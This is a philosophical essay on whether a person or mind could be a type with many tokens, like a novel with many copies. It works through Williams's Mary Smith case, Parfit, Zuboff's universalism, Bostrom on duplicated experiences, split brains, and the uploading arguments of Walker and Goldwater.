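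The word "mind" might instead apply to a body and a type together. Matthew Gotham has proposed something similar about books, and his *Property Inheritance, Deferred Reference and Copredication* (2021) defends the approach against Liebesman and Magidor's criticisms. As they describe his view, a book is a whole made up of a physical copy and the work it expresses. It is heavy because of the copy and informative because of the work. On a similar view of minds, A together with M would be awake, while B together with M would be asleep.

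These are two different wholes, so there would be no contradiction. But three copies of *Naming and Necessity* also make three wholes, and Liebesman and Magidor object that Gotham therefore cannot explain how it can be true that only one book is on the shelf. For the same reason, the proposal gives two minds, one in Leeds and one in Lima, whereas the type view was supposed to give one.

If defenders of the type view accept that M is never awake, just as the novel is never torn, they must also deny M many other states of mind. A's headache and A's irritation with the accounts are also passing conditions of A, so M would not inherit them either. M could have a good memory and a bad temper, but it would never remember anything or get angry. A mind would be worse off for that, though a novel is no worse for never being torn.

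## Williams and Parfit on persons as types

At the end of "Are Persons Bodies?", a 1970 essay collected in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams considers what it would be like to love a person who came in copies. The essay mostly defends the view that a person is a material body that thinks. Copies come up in connection with the objection he regards as most forceful, that someone might apparently get a new body and still be the same person.

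### Printing off more than one person

If persons are bodies, the same person must be the same body, just as the same whale must be the same mammal. Sydney Shoemaker had described an apparent exception, in which surgeons swap two men's brains and each man's memories and character go with his brain. Williams was not sure that the men really change bodies, but he saw an advantage in identifying people by their brains. Two bodies cannot both contain the whole of Smith's brain at the same time, so two people could never both qualify as Smith.

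If we go only by memory and character, two people may well qualify as Smith. A condition against branching would disqualify both. Olson finds such a condition arbitrary, and Williams pointed out a worse problem, which is that a man who failed to be Smith because he had a rival could become Smith by getting rid of the rival.

Williams then replaces the surgeons with a machine that reads all the information in a brain, stores it and puts it back. A man might go through this to have his brain repaired. Williams thinks it clear that the man would really remember his earlier life afterwards, unlike someone who has forgotten his childhood and learns about it again from an old diary. He would be the same man even if the repairs left him with a new brain. But if the machine can put the information into a new brain, it could presumably put it into a new brain in a new body, and then do so again, so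 that we could, in Williams's words, "print off more than one person".

In his view, everyone the machine printed would be the same person as the original and as each other, in a type sense of "same person".

### Two Smiths and three Robinsons

Suppose the machine has printed two people from Smith and three from Robinson, and all five are in a room. Williams says the room contains five persons in one sense and two in another, as with Peirce's two ways of counting words.

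The five people are s1, s2, r1, r2 and r3. There are five if we count by identity, but two if we count everyone from the same original as one person. We can write x ~ y for "x and y come from the same original". Like identity, this relation holds between everyone and themselves, works in both directions, and is transitive, so if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. Williams can therefore call all the Smiths the same person without the contradiction that branching produces for identity.

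However, the relation ~ lacks another feature of identity, which is that if x = y, whatever is true of x is true of y. For instance, s1 can have a cold while s2 is well, even though s1 ~ s2.

Williams describes a type-person as very roughly a class of bodies. The type-person Smith would be the class of all Smith bodies, and someone who met Smith on Monday and Tuesday might have met the same body twice or two different bodies. The class has to be relative to a time, because the machine may print more Smiths next year and a body that is a Smith now might later become an example of another type. This account suits Williams's larger purpose because each token-person can still be a body. When people say that two bodies are the same person, they mean only that the bodies belong to one type. Williams admits that the idea needs further investigation.

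Novels do not need this adjustment for time. A class consists of its members, so a class with an extra member is strictly a different class, but *Moby-Dick* remains the same novel when a publisher prints another thousand copies.

### Mary Smith and *Figaro*

Williams assumes that the people the machine produces do not share experiences once they exist, and he doubts that it is clear what sharing them would mean. They will therefore become less and less alike. Each will be an increasingly blurred or overwritten copy of the original and an increasingly distinct personality.

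A man in love with one of several Mary Smiths might be glad if they diverged, since the more they did, the surer he could be about what in particular he loved. He might love her *despite* her being a Mary Smith, much as people now may love someone in spite of a strong family resemblance.

Another man might love her simply as a Mary Smith. Williams thinks it is then unclear whether he loves *her* at all. He loves the type, and Williams compares this to loving a work of art that has many performances. The man might start comparing one Mary Smith with another. When he longed to be near Mary Smith, he might visit a very run-down one who lived nearby, as an opera lover will sit through a scratch provincial performance of *Figaro* when there is no other to hear. Williams says that "much of what we call loving a person would begin to crack". He takes this as a reason not to undervalue our actual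 situation, in which each person has one body. He grants that it is grotesquely misleading to say that loving a person is basically the same as loving a body, but he suspects that it is not a deep metaphysical mistake.

The comparison with *Figaro* fits the lover's behaviour better than Mary Smith's. A singer who departs from the score gets *Figaro* wrong, but a copy of Mary Smith who learns Portuguese after leaving the machine is still faithful to Mary Smith, since the original might have learned it too. Writing over a copy of a novel damages it, whereas a copy of Mary Smith could not form new memories without changing.

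Imaginary copies may also tell us little about actual love. *The reduplication problem* (1999), a page of Pomona College course notes, raises the objection that nobody actually has such copies. Even if a man loves the one real Mary Smith entirely for her mind, the mere possibility of other Mary Smiths does not seem enough to make him a lover of them all.

### Replacement and multiplication

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses the Mary Smith passage under the title "Am I a Token or a Type?" He agrees with Williams that loving a person-type would be disturbing and threaten much of what we value. But he suspects that Williams assumes anyone who does not love a particular body must love a type, and he thinks this is false.

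Parfit takes his counterexample from a community imagined by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Once a year, everyone over thirty enters a machine that destroys their brain and body and makes a replica, who has the same psychology and a body that has not aged. The machine could make several replicas of one person, but the community chooses not to do this. Parfit imagines moving there and falling in love with Mary Smith. He thinks that after she uses the machine, he ought to love the woman who comes out of it. He means that the best kind of love would continue, not that he has a moral duty to love her.

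He considers several explanations of why a lover's feelings might not carry over, and finds a bad reason behind each:

- The lover may believe that being the same person is a deep further fact, over and above physical and psychological continuity, which the machine fails to preserve. Parfit denies that there is any such fact.
- The lover may think that replication is nearly as bad as death and grieve for the first Mary Smith. Parfit holds that it is about as good as ordinary survival.
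- The lover may have loved that particular body. Parfit doubts that anyone loves in this way. Even a man with a purely physical obsession wants a certain kind of body, and Mary Smith's identical twin would do just as well.
- The love may have stopped for no reason, in which case it was an inferior kind of love.

Ordinary love could not pass to the twin, because it involves a shared history. Parfit thinks the replica differs from the twin because she has "quasi-memories" of the relationship. These are like memories, except that the person who has them need not have had the original experiences.

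Parfit says that calling each year's Mary Smith in Nagel's community another token of a type misdescribes her, because it ignores the continuity of her life. She is a particular individual who moves to a new body every year. Parfit compares such a being to a phoenix, which has the body of one bird after another.

Parfit finds Williams's vocabulary of types and tokens useful only when several replicas of someone exist at the same time. He says that fifty replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty would be well described as tokens of one person-type. He agrees with Williams that loving the type would be very different from ordinary love.

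The mind M, with a body at work in Leeds and another asleep in Lima, is like the fifty Garbos in having more than one body at once. Nagel's Mary Smith has only one body at a time, so she is awake when that body is awake and asleep when it is asleep. Parfit's case for a single person with many bodies therefore avoids the puzzle of how one mind could be awake and asleep at once.

### A copied past

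Foster (2018), in *What Matters in Love*, criticizes Parfit's view of the yearly replacements, arguing that Parfit did not fully appreciate how far Williams was making a claim about love and not about identity. Parfit's reply does rely heavily on his theory of survival. He argues that the replica is Mary Smith, or is related to her in a way that is about as good, and infers that her lover should love the replica. But a lover might accept everything Parfit says about survival and still care whether the replica has the body they knew last year. Williams's own worry about *Figaro*, though, concerned Mary Smiths who exist at the same time, and Parfit concedes the point about them.

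Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, thinks that the lover would be entitled to care whether a replica had replaced the beloved. Drawing on work by Robert Kraut, he compares love to a proper name. People may first name someone because of what she is like, but the name then belongs to her and does not transfer to a stranger exactly like her. He thinks love can likewise begin with someone's qualities and become attached to an individual with a particular past. A replica has only a simulated version of that past, even if her quasi-memories are perfect.

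Grau notes that the case is less clear if a person divides, because both resulting people share one real history. So for someone who loved M before the copying, it could matter how A and B came about. A and B would both have a claim to the years the couple spent together if the original split in two like an amoeba, but neither would if a machine read the original's brain and built both bodies from scratch.

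Parfit may be right that we would love a replica and have good reasons to. Milligan, in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, allows this but denies that all the reasons would be the same as before. His main example is Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an ocean on a distant planet sends a man called Kelvin a duplicate of his dead wife. The duplicate may have his wife's sense of humour, which is a reason to love either woman. Other reasons apply to only one of them, since his wife was there during the marriage and the duplicate is in trouble with him on the space station.

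In Williams's terms, the sense of humour is a reason to love the type, while the marriage and the trouble on the station are reasons to love one token. Most love probably depends on both kinds of reason. If so, a lover faced with several Mary Smiths could love them all as performances of the same work and also love one in particular, but his reasons for preferring her would have to come from what he had been through with her.

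### Whether a type can love anyone back

Parfit also objects to loving a person-type because the type cannot love anybody in return. He thinks a type is abstract and can no more love someone than the number nine can. In one sense of the word, he says, a type could not cease to exist, even if the Universe were destroyed. One of the fifty Garbos could regard herself as a token of a type but not, in Parfit's view, as the type itself.

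Parfit allows that loving him might be a feature of a person-type, so that all of its many tokens would love him. Loving Parfit would then be part of what the type is like, as hibernation is part of what the grizzly bear is like, but the type itself would not love him. He could have mutual love with one, two or three of the tokens. But he would have a separate history with each, and as these histories became more important, they would lead him away from loving the type.

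Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that only an abstract mind could be uploaded, and he defends the idea of loving a type. He points out that people properly love a book or a symphony itself, not just a copy or performance of it. This is true, and Williams would have agreed, since *Figaro* was his own example. But the thought of loving a *person* that way disturbed him. People can be hurt when a person they love does not love them back, which does not happen with a symphony.

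Goldwater's other reply is stronger. He says that if one person is a type, then we all are, so the lover and the loved are capable of exactly the same things. Parfit imagines a living human being pining for something like a number. A defender of the type view can reject that description, because the human being who pines would also be a token of a person-type, and the person who loves would be that type.

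This treats the two parties alike but leaves open whether both can love or neither can. If neither can, nobody has ever loved anyone, which is a much worse result than loving something that, like an opera, cannot love back. Goldwater suggests we might say that a type loves someone indirectly, because of what the bodies that embody it do. He does not regard his replies as decisive.

Indirect love is easy enough to understand when the loved person has one body. But suppose one Mary Smith adores a man and another, who once shared an office with him, cannot stand him. The two women have the same memories from before the machine copied her and different memories since. If he asks whether Mary Smith loves him, his question is much like asking whether M is awake.

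### How many people in the room are asleep?

Suppose that s2 is asleep and that the other Smith and all three Robinsons are awake. "One Smith is awake and one is asleep" is then no more puzzling than "one copy of the book is open and one is closed". "One" refers to a different body each time, and neither body is both awake and asleep. s2 also seems to remain a token of the Smith type while asleep, because the machine gave both Smiths the same memories and character, and s2 will still have them after the nap.

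The numbers are less neat if we count types, because they depend on whether we apply the "any" rule or the "all" rule to Smith.

| What we count | Awake | Asleep | Total in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Types, by the "any" rule | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Types, by the "all" rule | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the tokens add up. The "any" rule counts Smith twice, and the "all" rule leaves Smith out.

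If a library owns two copies of *Emma* and three of *Middlemarch*, and has lent out one *Emma*, it has two titles on the shelves and one on loan, but only two titles altogether, because *Emma* is both on loan and on the shelf. The same explanation would work for Smith only if being asleep is more like being on loan, which can be true of a title, than like being torn, which is true only of a particular copy.

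Nagel also described a day-person, who exists only as long as a stream of consciousness continues without a break and so dies when that stream is interrupted by sleep. Assuming that s2 is not dreaming, there are four day-persons in the room, all of them awake, and there could never be a day-person who was asleep. Parfit accepts that day-persons exist, but thinks the concept draws its boundaries in unimportant places, since breaks in consciousness do not destroy the continuity of a mental life.

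Someone might instead say that Smith the type is not a further thing that could be awake or asleep. "There are two persons here, in the type sense" would mean only that the five bodies fall into two groups. This is close to Williams's suggestion that a type-person is a class of bodies. Asking whether Smith is awake would be like asking whether the Jones family is up when we already know that the parents are at breakfast and the children are in bed, so there is nothing left to find out.

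This reading removes the puzzle, but it also makes being a type much less appealing. Parfit notes that Williams doesn't say what the original Mary Smith ought to think before the machine destroys her body. If "Mary Smith will survive" means only that some later bodies will belong to the same group as hers, she can still ask whether *she* will ever wake up.

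## Zuboff's argument that an experience is like a novel

When Mary Smith asks whether *she* will ever wake up, she is asking about herself as a subject, meaning whoever has an experience. In his 1990 article *One Self*, Zuboff answers that she will wake up if anybody does.

Arnold Zuboff is an American philosopher who taught at University College London. In 1961, when he was starting high school, he decided that an experience, like a novel, is a type, so that two brains in exactly the same state share one experience and one subject. By 1983 he was convinced that the brains need not be in the same state, and that every conscious being is the same subject.

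### Two brains on an operating table

Suppose a scientist has removed your brain and put it at the left end of an operating table. At the right end lies an exact duplicate with the same memories. Electrodes give both brains the signals yours would have received from your body, so it seems to you that nothing has happened. Most people would say that two subjects are having two experiences, just as two ashtrays of the same design are two ashtrays.

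The scientist now exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so fast that the activity in both brains continues undisturbed. You still seem to be on the left. Surely you haven't moved to the right end of the table along with a quarter of your brain, and it makes little sense to say that you are now one-quarter somebody else. Exchanging the second, third and fourth quarters is no different, so you still seem to be on the left after all four exchanges. But the scientist could have produced the same final arrangement by swapping the two whole brains, and then we would say that you had moved to the right.

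| What the scientist does | Where your original brain tissue is | Where you seem to be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All on the left | Left |
| Exchanges one quarter | Three quarters left, one quarter right | Left |
| Exchanges two quarters | Half left, half right | Left |
| Exchanges three quarters | One quarter left, three quarters right | Left |
| Exchanges all four quarters | All on the right | Left |
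| Swaps the brains whole | All on the right | Right |

In the last two rows, the same tissue is in the same places, doing the same things. Only the history differs, and Zuboff finds it very implausible that history could determine which end of the table you are at. His solution is that there was only ever one subject, having one experience in both brains. That subject is at both ends of the table before and after either procedure, so there is no need to choose between left and right.

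But the answers to some questions of this kind do depend on history. If two football clubs exchanged one player a week until each had the other's whole squad, the clubs would have stayed where they were. If the clubs instead moved into each other's grounds overnight, the same players would end up on the same pitches, but the clubs would have changed places. Someone who believes in two subjects could say that the subjects also stay put in one procedure and move in the other. Zuboff needs subjects to be unlike clubs, and many people will feel that they are. We can decide by convention which club is which, but it seems we couldn't decide that way whether you are about to wake up on the left.

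*Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) rejects the set-up, arguing that nobody could copy a conscious state. If that is right, there is no exact duplicate to exchange parts with. The objection would also remove many puzzles about duplication that did not originate with Zuboff.

### Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*

Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* side by side in a bookshop are copies of one novel, with one Huck. Zuboff suggests buying both, cutting each down the spine at the same page and swapping the first halves. Half of the left-hand copy is now on the right, but the novel and Huck are unaffected, and nobody would ask whether Huck had moved. Zuboff has done this in his talks, though he admits that people who watch are no better placed to judge the matter than people who only imagine it.

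Zuboff calls a novel a "detailed type", which exists as long as it has at least one copy. If an experience is like a novel in this way, it exists wherever and whenever some brain has the right pattern of activity. Suppose a meteorite kills you while you are reading, and somewhere in a very large universe an exact duplicate of you keeps reading. Zuboff concludes that you keep reading, even if the duplicate lives billions of years later. He was worried about death at the time and found this exciting.

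To explain why the idea seems so strange, Zuboff imagines a country where nobody has ever seen two copies of the same book. People there might not distinguish a novel from the volume containing it until a philosopher asked them to imagine a second volume containing the same novel. We may be in the same position, because we have never encountered a second copy of one of our own experiences.

The story shows how we could have overlooked a difference between an experience and its copies, but it doesn't show that there is one. The same philosopher could ask people who had only ever seen one ashtray to imagine another just like it, and they would be right to count two ashtrays. The reason for thinking that experiences are like novels and not like ashtrays has to come from the exchange of brain quarters. The comparison adds a familiar example of something that remains one thing and doesn't move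 while its copies trade parts.

A novel, however, has no point of view of its own. Huck tells his story in the first person in *Huckleberry Finn*, but nobody inside the book sees the Mississippi. Nobody in it wonders which copy he is in either, whereas you could wonder which end of the table you were at.

Zuboff treats the feeling that I am *here* and that an experience is *mine* as part of the pattern. Both brains have it, as both copies of the novel have the same setting and perspective. If you think "I am the one on the left", the same thought occurs in the brain on the right, and nothing in the thought picks out one brain. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know from feeling alone that there are two subjects. But an experience doesn't need a reader as a novel's perspective does, so the comparison cannot explain why there is a subject at all.

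It is also harder to say what counts as a copy of an experience than what counts as a copy of a book. In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff describes scientists who keep a man's brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. A drunken watchman splits the brain in half. The scientists put the halves in separate laboratories and feed each one the impulses it would have received from the other. They reason that neither half could register the difference, and on the same grounds they keep dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. Finally, an attendant realises that if none of these changes matters, one neuron of each sort, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience.

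Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett edited the anthology in which the story appeared. According to *Nothing happens in the Universe of the Everett Interpretation* (2012), they replied that one might as well claim to have all the world's books after printing each letter of the alphabet once. They are right about books, since a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* needs its letters in order. But Zuboff meant the ending to be absurd, because he was attacking theories in which the arrangement of the neurons does not matter.

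In the brain exchange, both brains stay whole and keep working, just as both copies of the novel keep all their chapters, so the exchange does not go wrong in the same way. Still, the argument from brain quarters repeats a step that looks harmless each time, which is how the scientists in the story get into trouble.

### Where small steps lead

The brain exchange may be a sorites, an argument that makes the same mistake as reasoning that, because a heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, it is still a heap after losing them all. After two quarters have changed places, there may be no fact about whether you are on the left or the right. The exchange would then show only that "where you are" is vague.

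Zuboff agrees that when half of your original brain is at each end of the table, there may be no answer to which brain is yours. He says the same about tables and copies of novels. But he thinks a subject is present in an experience either completely or not at all, so a pain cannot be partly yours.

Zuboff relies on this again in what he calls the continuum argument. If one of your atoms, memories or genes had been different, you would still have existed, fully present in the slightly different body or mind. A further small difference would not have removed you either. By adding such differences one at a time, we can get from you to any other conscious being, and he concludes that you are all of them.

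Zuboff denies that his argument is a sorites. The number of grains is relevant to whether something is a heap, even though one grain makes no noticeable difference. In his argument, he says, the small steps show that the changing property was never relevant. He compares his reasoning to that of a follower of Newton who imagines firing a cannonball faster and faster until it orbits the earth as the moon does. The ball doesn't turn from earthly matter into heavenly matter at any speed, so the moon's motion is no reason to think the moon is made of special matter.

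The cannonball example is convincing because we already have good reason to think that speed does not change what a thing is made of. We have no such agreement about persons. Someone who believes that you are your brain will say that brain tissue is as relevant to you as grains are to a heap. Parfit, who denied that there is any deep further fact about who someone is, would not accept that the question "Will that be me?" must have a yes or no answer. Zuboff's argument is strongest against people who think that the question must have such an answer and that they are separate subjects, which is probably most people.

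### Two brains in the same pain

Even if the exchange shows that something is wrong with our ideas about subjects, it may not show how many experiences there are. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. He calls this view Duplication and the alternative, that there is only one experience, Unification. The only explicit opinion he could find in the literature was Zuboff's, in favour of Unification. He leaves aside how many persons there are, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at the same time.

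In Bostrom's view, there are two experiences throughout the operation, one for each lump of working brain. This is so whether we say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put and exchanged all their matter. He seems right that the puzzle about *which* subject is where does not settle how many subjects there are. To conclude from the puzzle that there is only one, Zuboff must also assume that if there were two, there would always be a fact about which was which.

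One of Bostrom's own arguments for Duplication concerns a person who is thinking of copying a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy will add no pain, and there seems to be no moral objection to making it. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible state of a human brain will occur somewhere whatever we do. Unification then has the worse consequence that nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

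He makes a similar point about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by chance. We can trust our reading because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. But if we count experiences as we count novels, each exact experience occurs only once, and the mistaken ones are no rarer than the accurate ones.

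Bostrom also thinks that Unification is odd in itself. If it were true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34, when it returns to states that have occurred elsewhere. Of Bostrom's arguments, this is the least serious problem for Zuboff, who can say that two brains in the same state both have the experience, just as copies from the first and second printings of *Huckleberry Finn* both contain the novel.

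The case of the copied pain is more serious. Printing another copy of a sad novel does not add a sad novel, and if experiences are like novels, a second brain in the same agony adds no agony. Zuboff could reply that there is *more* of the one pain, though not more pains. He does something like this when he discusses how to guess wisely when many people might be guessing, and recommends the guess likely to produce a greater amount of "experiential content" of being right. But those people have different experiences. If an exact duplicate also counts as more content, we are counting tokens again, and the brain exchange was supposed to show that tokens do not matter.

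Bostrom thinks the number of experiences need not even be a whole number. He imagines splitting every wire of a conscious copper-wire computer lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, which leaves two computers running the same program. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond separately if it received different signals. But if the insulation leaks at random, the halves are only partly independent, and Bostrom suggests that there might be a fractional number of experiences, all of which feel exactly the same. Zuboff's all-or-nothing subject would have to be wholly present in each fraction.

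### A jab in the back and a friendly voice

The two brains discussed so far match in every detail, so the exchange is a poor guide to M, the mind with one body doing accounts in Leeds and another asleep in Lima. If two brains share an experience only when they are in exactly the same state, a waking brain and a sleeping one share none.

In the second part of his article, "Against Types", Zuboff lets the brains differ. Both have been having the same experience, so if the brain exchange worked, there has been one subject. Now one brain registers a jab in the back and the other a friendly voice. Which will you experience next?

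The comparison with *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't help here, because all copies of the novel contain the same story. A copy in which Huck stayed at home would be misprinted or would contain a different book, but neither the jab nor the voice is a misprint.

Zuboff turns instead to people whose brains surgeons had divided to control epilepsy. The operation cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers flashed a word such as "spoon" so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patient, whose speech depended on the left hemisphere, would report seeing nothing. But the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out a spoon from among hidden objects. When the experimenter asked what the hand was holding, the patient typically did not know.

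Zuboff objects to the view that the patient has become two subjects. If a stroke had destroyed either hemisphere, he argues, we would have said that the original person lived on in the other. Anyone who counts two subjects when both hemispheres are intact faces the problem of branching.

Zuboff adapts an example of Parfit's to make the question more personal. There is a concert on the radio tonight that you have long wanted to hear, but you have to study something dreary. You press a button that temporarily disconnects your hemispheres, and send the concert to one and the studying to the other. Will you have a good evening? He answers that you will both enjoy the concert and suffer through the studying, and that each will mistakenly seem to be all that you are experiencing.

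He says the same about the jab and the voice. Both will be yours because both will have what he calls immediacy, the quality of being present at first hand to whoever is having the experience. All experience has this quality, so Zuboff concludes that all experience is yours, no matter whose body it occurs in. He calls this view universalism. He also argues from probability that your existence would otherwise be an incredible stroke of luck.

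The obvious objection to Zuboff's view is that you are not aware of other people's experiences. He replies that you are not aware of all your own either. The fifth bite of your breakfast thirty-eight days ago was yours, although you have forgotten it. The sensations in his feet have little connection with his experience of writing a sentence, but both are his. He thinks memory and attention let us discover that an experience is ours but don't make it ours. He compares people who treat them as essential to someone who has seen only one red object and thinks anything red must have the same shape.

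### One owner or one quality

Zuboff's account needs each split-brain patient to be one subject with unconnected experiences, but philosophers disagree about whether this is so. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and ‘Split’ Brains*, argues that each patient has two minds, each a subject of experience, although the patient is still one of us. A paper on phenomenal disunities in the split brain describes a third position, defended by Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, that the patient's consciousness remains unified and only access to it is divided, so that information in one hemisphere is not available to the other. If they are right, the patient is one subject but does not have the unconnected experiences.

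The problem of branching also doesn't force us to accept a single subject. Someone who treats persons as types can say that each hemisphere continues the same person-type without agreeing that one subject both hears the concert and studies. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) considers a similar choice about a man called Bob and his replica. We could say that there is still one Bob, who has some thoughts relative to one body and others relative to the second. The paper prefers what it calls the straightforward description, that there was one person before the replication and there are now two.

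Even if one person could have both experiences in these cases, that would not show that one person has everyone's experiences. Two people on opposite sides of the world can each say "I am here" without being in the same place. Similarly, every experience might seem to be *mine* to whoever has it, even if no one person has them all.

Zuboff gives the most general form of his reply in *Finding Myself* (2025), excerpted in Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism*. He thinks we should reverse the usual assumption that an experience is mine because the thing having it is me. In his view, the experience is mine because of its first-person character, and whatever is having it is therefore me. On this account, there is no prior fact about which thing I am that could keep a stranger's experience from being mine. If we accept the reversal, it removes the objection, but people who believe in separate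 subjects can agree that every experience has a first-person character and still ask whose it is.

In *One Self*, Zuboff changes his literary comparison to suit the wider view. The subject now depends on an abstract type, such as *writing*, which is the same in every book, rather than a detailed type, such as *Huckleberry Finn*. He means that any being with immediate experience has everything it takes to be you, not that you *are* the abstract type. He is not proposing a strange new substance or expecting people to read each other's minds, just as calling various books "writing" does not add a strange new book to the library.

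The comparison with writing is much weaker than the earlier one with two volumes of *Huckleberry Finn*, which gave us a reason to count one thing where we might have counted two. *Emma* and *Middlemarch* are both writing, but they are still two novels, by different authors. Everyone can agree that your experience and mine share a quality, as two patients can share a kind of pain, but Zuboff needs them to share an owner, and the comparison with writing gives no example of that.

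### A single awakening

Zuboff comes closest to the case of Leeds and Lima in a story about a huge hotel full of drugged sleepers. In one version of a game, the organisers wake a sleeper only if seventy-five coin tosses come out in a particular order. In another, they wake everyone. Zuboff says that if universalism is true, I will wake up whichever game they play, and there will be "a single awakening" however many bodies open their eyes.

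By this reasoning, the subject is awake if one body is awake, even if the others are asleep. The body in Leeds is awake at noon, so the subject is awake. If the body in Lima is in a dreamless sleep, there is no experience there for the subject to have. This gives Zuboff a reason to accept the asymmetrical rule about waking and sleeping.

If the body in Lima is dreaming of a flood, the subject is both adding up figures and running from the water. Zuboff would presumably treat this like the concert and the studying. The dream and the accounts exclude each other only in that neither includes the other. He already accepts a stranger case, in which brain damage has cut off a patient's speech from vision. He takes each such patient to be one subject, even though the patient may report being blind while finding their way around by sight.

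However, the subject that is awake in Leeds is also the subject in the accountant next door, whom nobody has copied, so it is not M in particular. Zuboff classes minds with brains and tables, as things whose identity can be partial or indeterminate. In his view, there are many minds but only one self. He can say without contradiction that the mind in Leeds is awake and the mind in Lima is asleep, but he has then given up the claim that one *mind* is in both places, or at least made it a matter of degree.

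Zuboff's self hardly ever sleeps, since somebody somewhere is nearly always awake. Aquinas saw a similar defect in Averroes's doctrine, which implied that a shared intellect would go on understanding while individual people did not. Suppose the accountant in Leeds says one morning, "I was asleep by eleven." That can be true of a body in Leeds, or of a mind. If Zuboff is right, it was not true of the self, which was awake in Lima, where it was six in the evening.

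## Uploading and the mind that could be copied like a book

Zuboff's self would be little comfort to someone who hoped to escape death by moving into a computer, because it belongs equally to everyone who stays behind. Uploading has to move one particular person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested that a person is a pattern. He pointed out that even long-lived brain cells replace their molecules within a month, and compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always different.

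In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) describes this pattern in terms of cognitive science, as including the brain's sensory systems, attention, reasoning and memories, and overall the algorithm that the brain computes. An algorithm can run on silicon or neurons, and on two machines as easily as one. Williams had imagined a machine for printing people while defending the view that persons are bodies. The type view gained a new purpose when people hoped to use such a machine, because they needed to know who would come out of it.

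### The same *Hamlet*

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's survival depends on the body or on psychology. Walker thinks both sides are partly right. In his theory, bodily continuity determines whether someone is the same token, and psychological continuity whether they are the same type. If a machine scanned him, destroyed his body and built a thousand replicas, the original token would be gone, but the person-type Mark Walker would have a thousand tokens.

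He uses this distinction against the following argument:

1. The replicas X, Y and Z of an original person are numerically distinct, meaning that there are three of them.
2. Preserving personal identity requires preserving numerical identity.
3. So X, Y and Z do not all preserve the identity of the original.

Walker thinks "identity" is ambiguous here. To show this, he applies the argument to *Hamlet*, with Shakespeare's manuscript as the original and later copies as the replicas.

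If we count tokens, the first premise is true, since your copy and mine are separate books. But the second premise then implies that *Hamlet* survives only as long as Shakespeare's manuscript does, which Walker rejects because the manuscript disappeared long ago and people still read the play. If we count types, the second premise is true, since *Hamlet* survives only if that same play still exists. But the first premise then implies that you and I are reading different plays, which he also rejects. Both premises seem true only if we count tokens in the first and types in the second.

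An opponent could insist that persons, unlike plays, survive only as tokens. Walker replies that this assumes the point in dispute. A critic in *Personal identity and uploading by Mark Walker*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks there are good reasons to insist on it. The critic finds it surprising to be told that one is an abstract entity, and points out that people normally identify each other by their bodies. The critic has also never heard of anyone counting two bodies as one person because their minds were alike. But nobody has had the opportunity to do so, just as nobody in Zuboff's imaginary country had seen two copies of one book.

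### Five cases

Walker also argues that his theory makes sense of how people react to certain stories, two of them from Parfit. In the first, a Teletransporter scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In the second, a newer model leaves the traveller unharmed.

In his own story, aliens warn you that within twelve hours a massive stroke will erase many of your memories and impair your intelligence. They can build a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most of the people he asked wanted the replica to survive. He compares this to choosing between an unknown play in Shakespeare's handwriting that is missing its last two pages and a complete copy by one of Shakespeare's lackeys. In another story, scientists discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night to protect us from radiation.

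| Case | Original token | Type | What the theory is meant to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter to Mars | Gone | Survives | Why people hesitate to lose a token just to save three weeks' travel |
| Stroke, if you choose the replica | Gone | Survives in good condition | Why the loss seems worth it |
| Replacement every night | Gone after a day | Survives | Why the news would not convince us that we were born last night |
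| Teletransporter that spares the traveller | Survives | Survives on both planets | Why the person on Earth has the better claim to be the traveller |
| Several replicas and no original | Gone | Survives in every replica | Why we need not pick one replica as the real person |

The reactions in the first four rows are fairly weak evidence. A theory with two kinds of survival can fit almost any preference by giving more weight to one kind or the other. Someone who thinks persons are bodies also has a simpler explanation: people avoid the Teletransporter because it would kill them. The last row is stronger evidence, because there the theory avoids a contradiction.

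### Faxing a person

Goldwater arrives at the type view by asking what uploading would involve. As a child he could not understand how his father's fax machine sent paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. He eventually realised that a fax machine is a kind of remote-controlled printer. The paper stays where it is while the machine scans it and sends instructions, and the machine at the other end marks a second sheet in the same way.

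He thinks all sending of information works like this. People who speak into a telephone still have their voices afterwards, as they would not if they posted their larynxes in a box. His argument about minds can be set out in five steps:

1. Sending information produces a duplicate of it at the other end.
2. A concrete particular, such as a sheet of paper or a brain, cannot travel in this way, because what appears at the other end is a second sheet or a second brain.
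3. Something abstract can, because it can have instances at both ends.
4. Uploading a mind consists in sending information.
5. So uploading can preserve a mind only if the mind is abstract.

If a mind is abstract, it could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Goldwater does not claim that minds are abstract, so someone who is sure that they are concrete can accept his argument and conclude that uploading is impossible.

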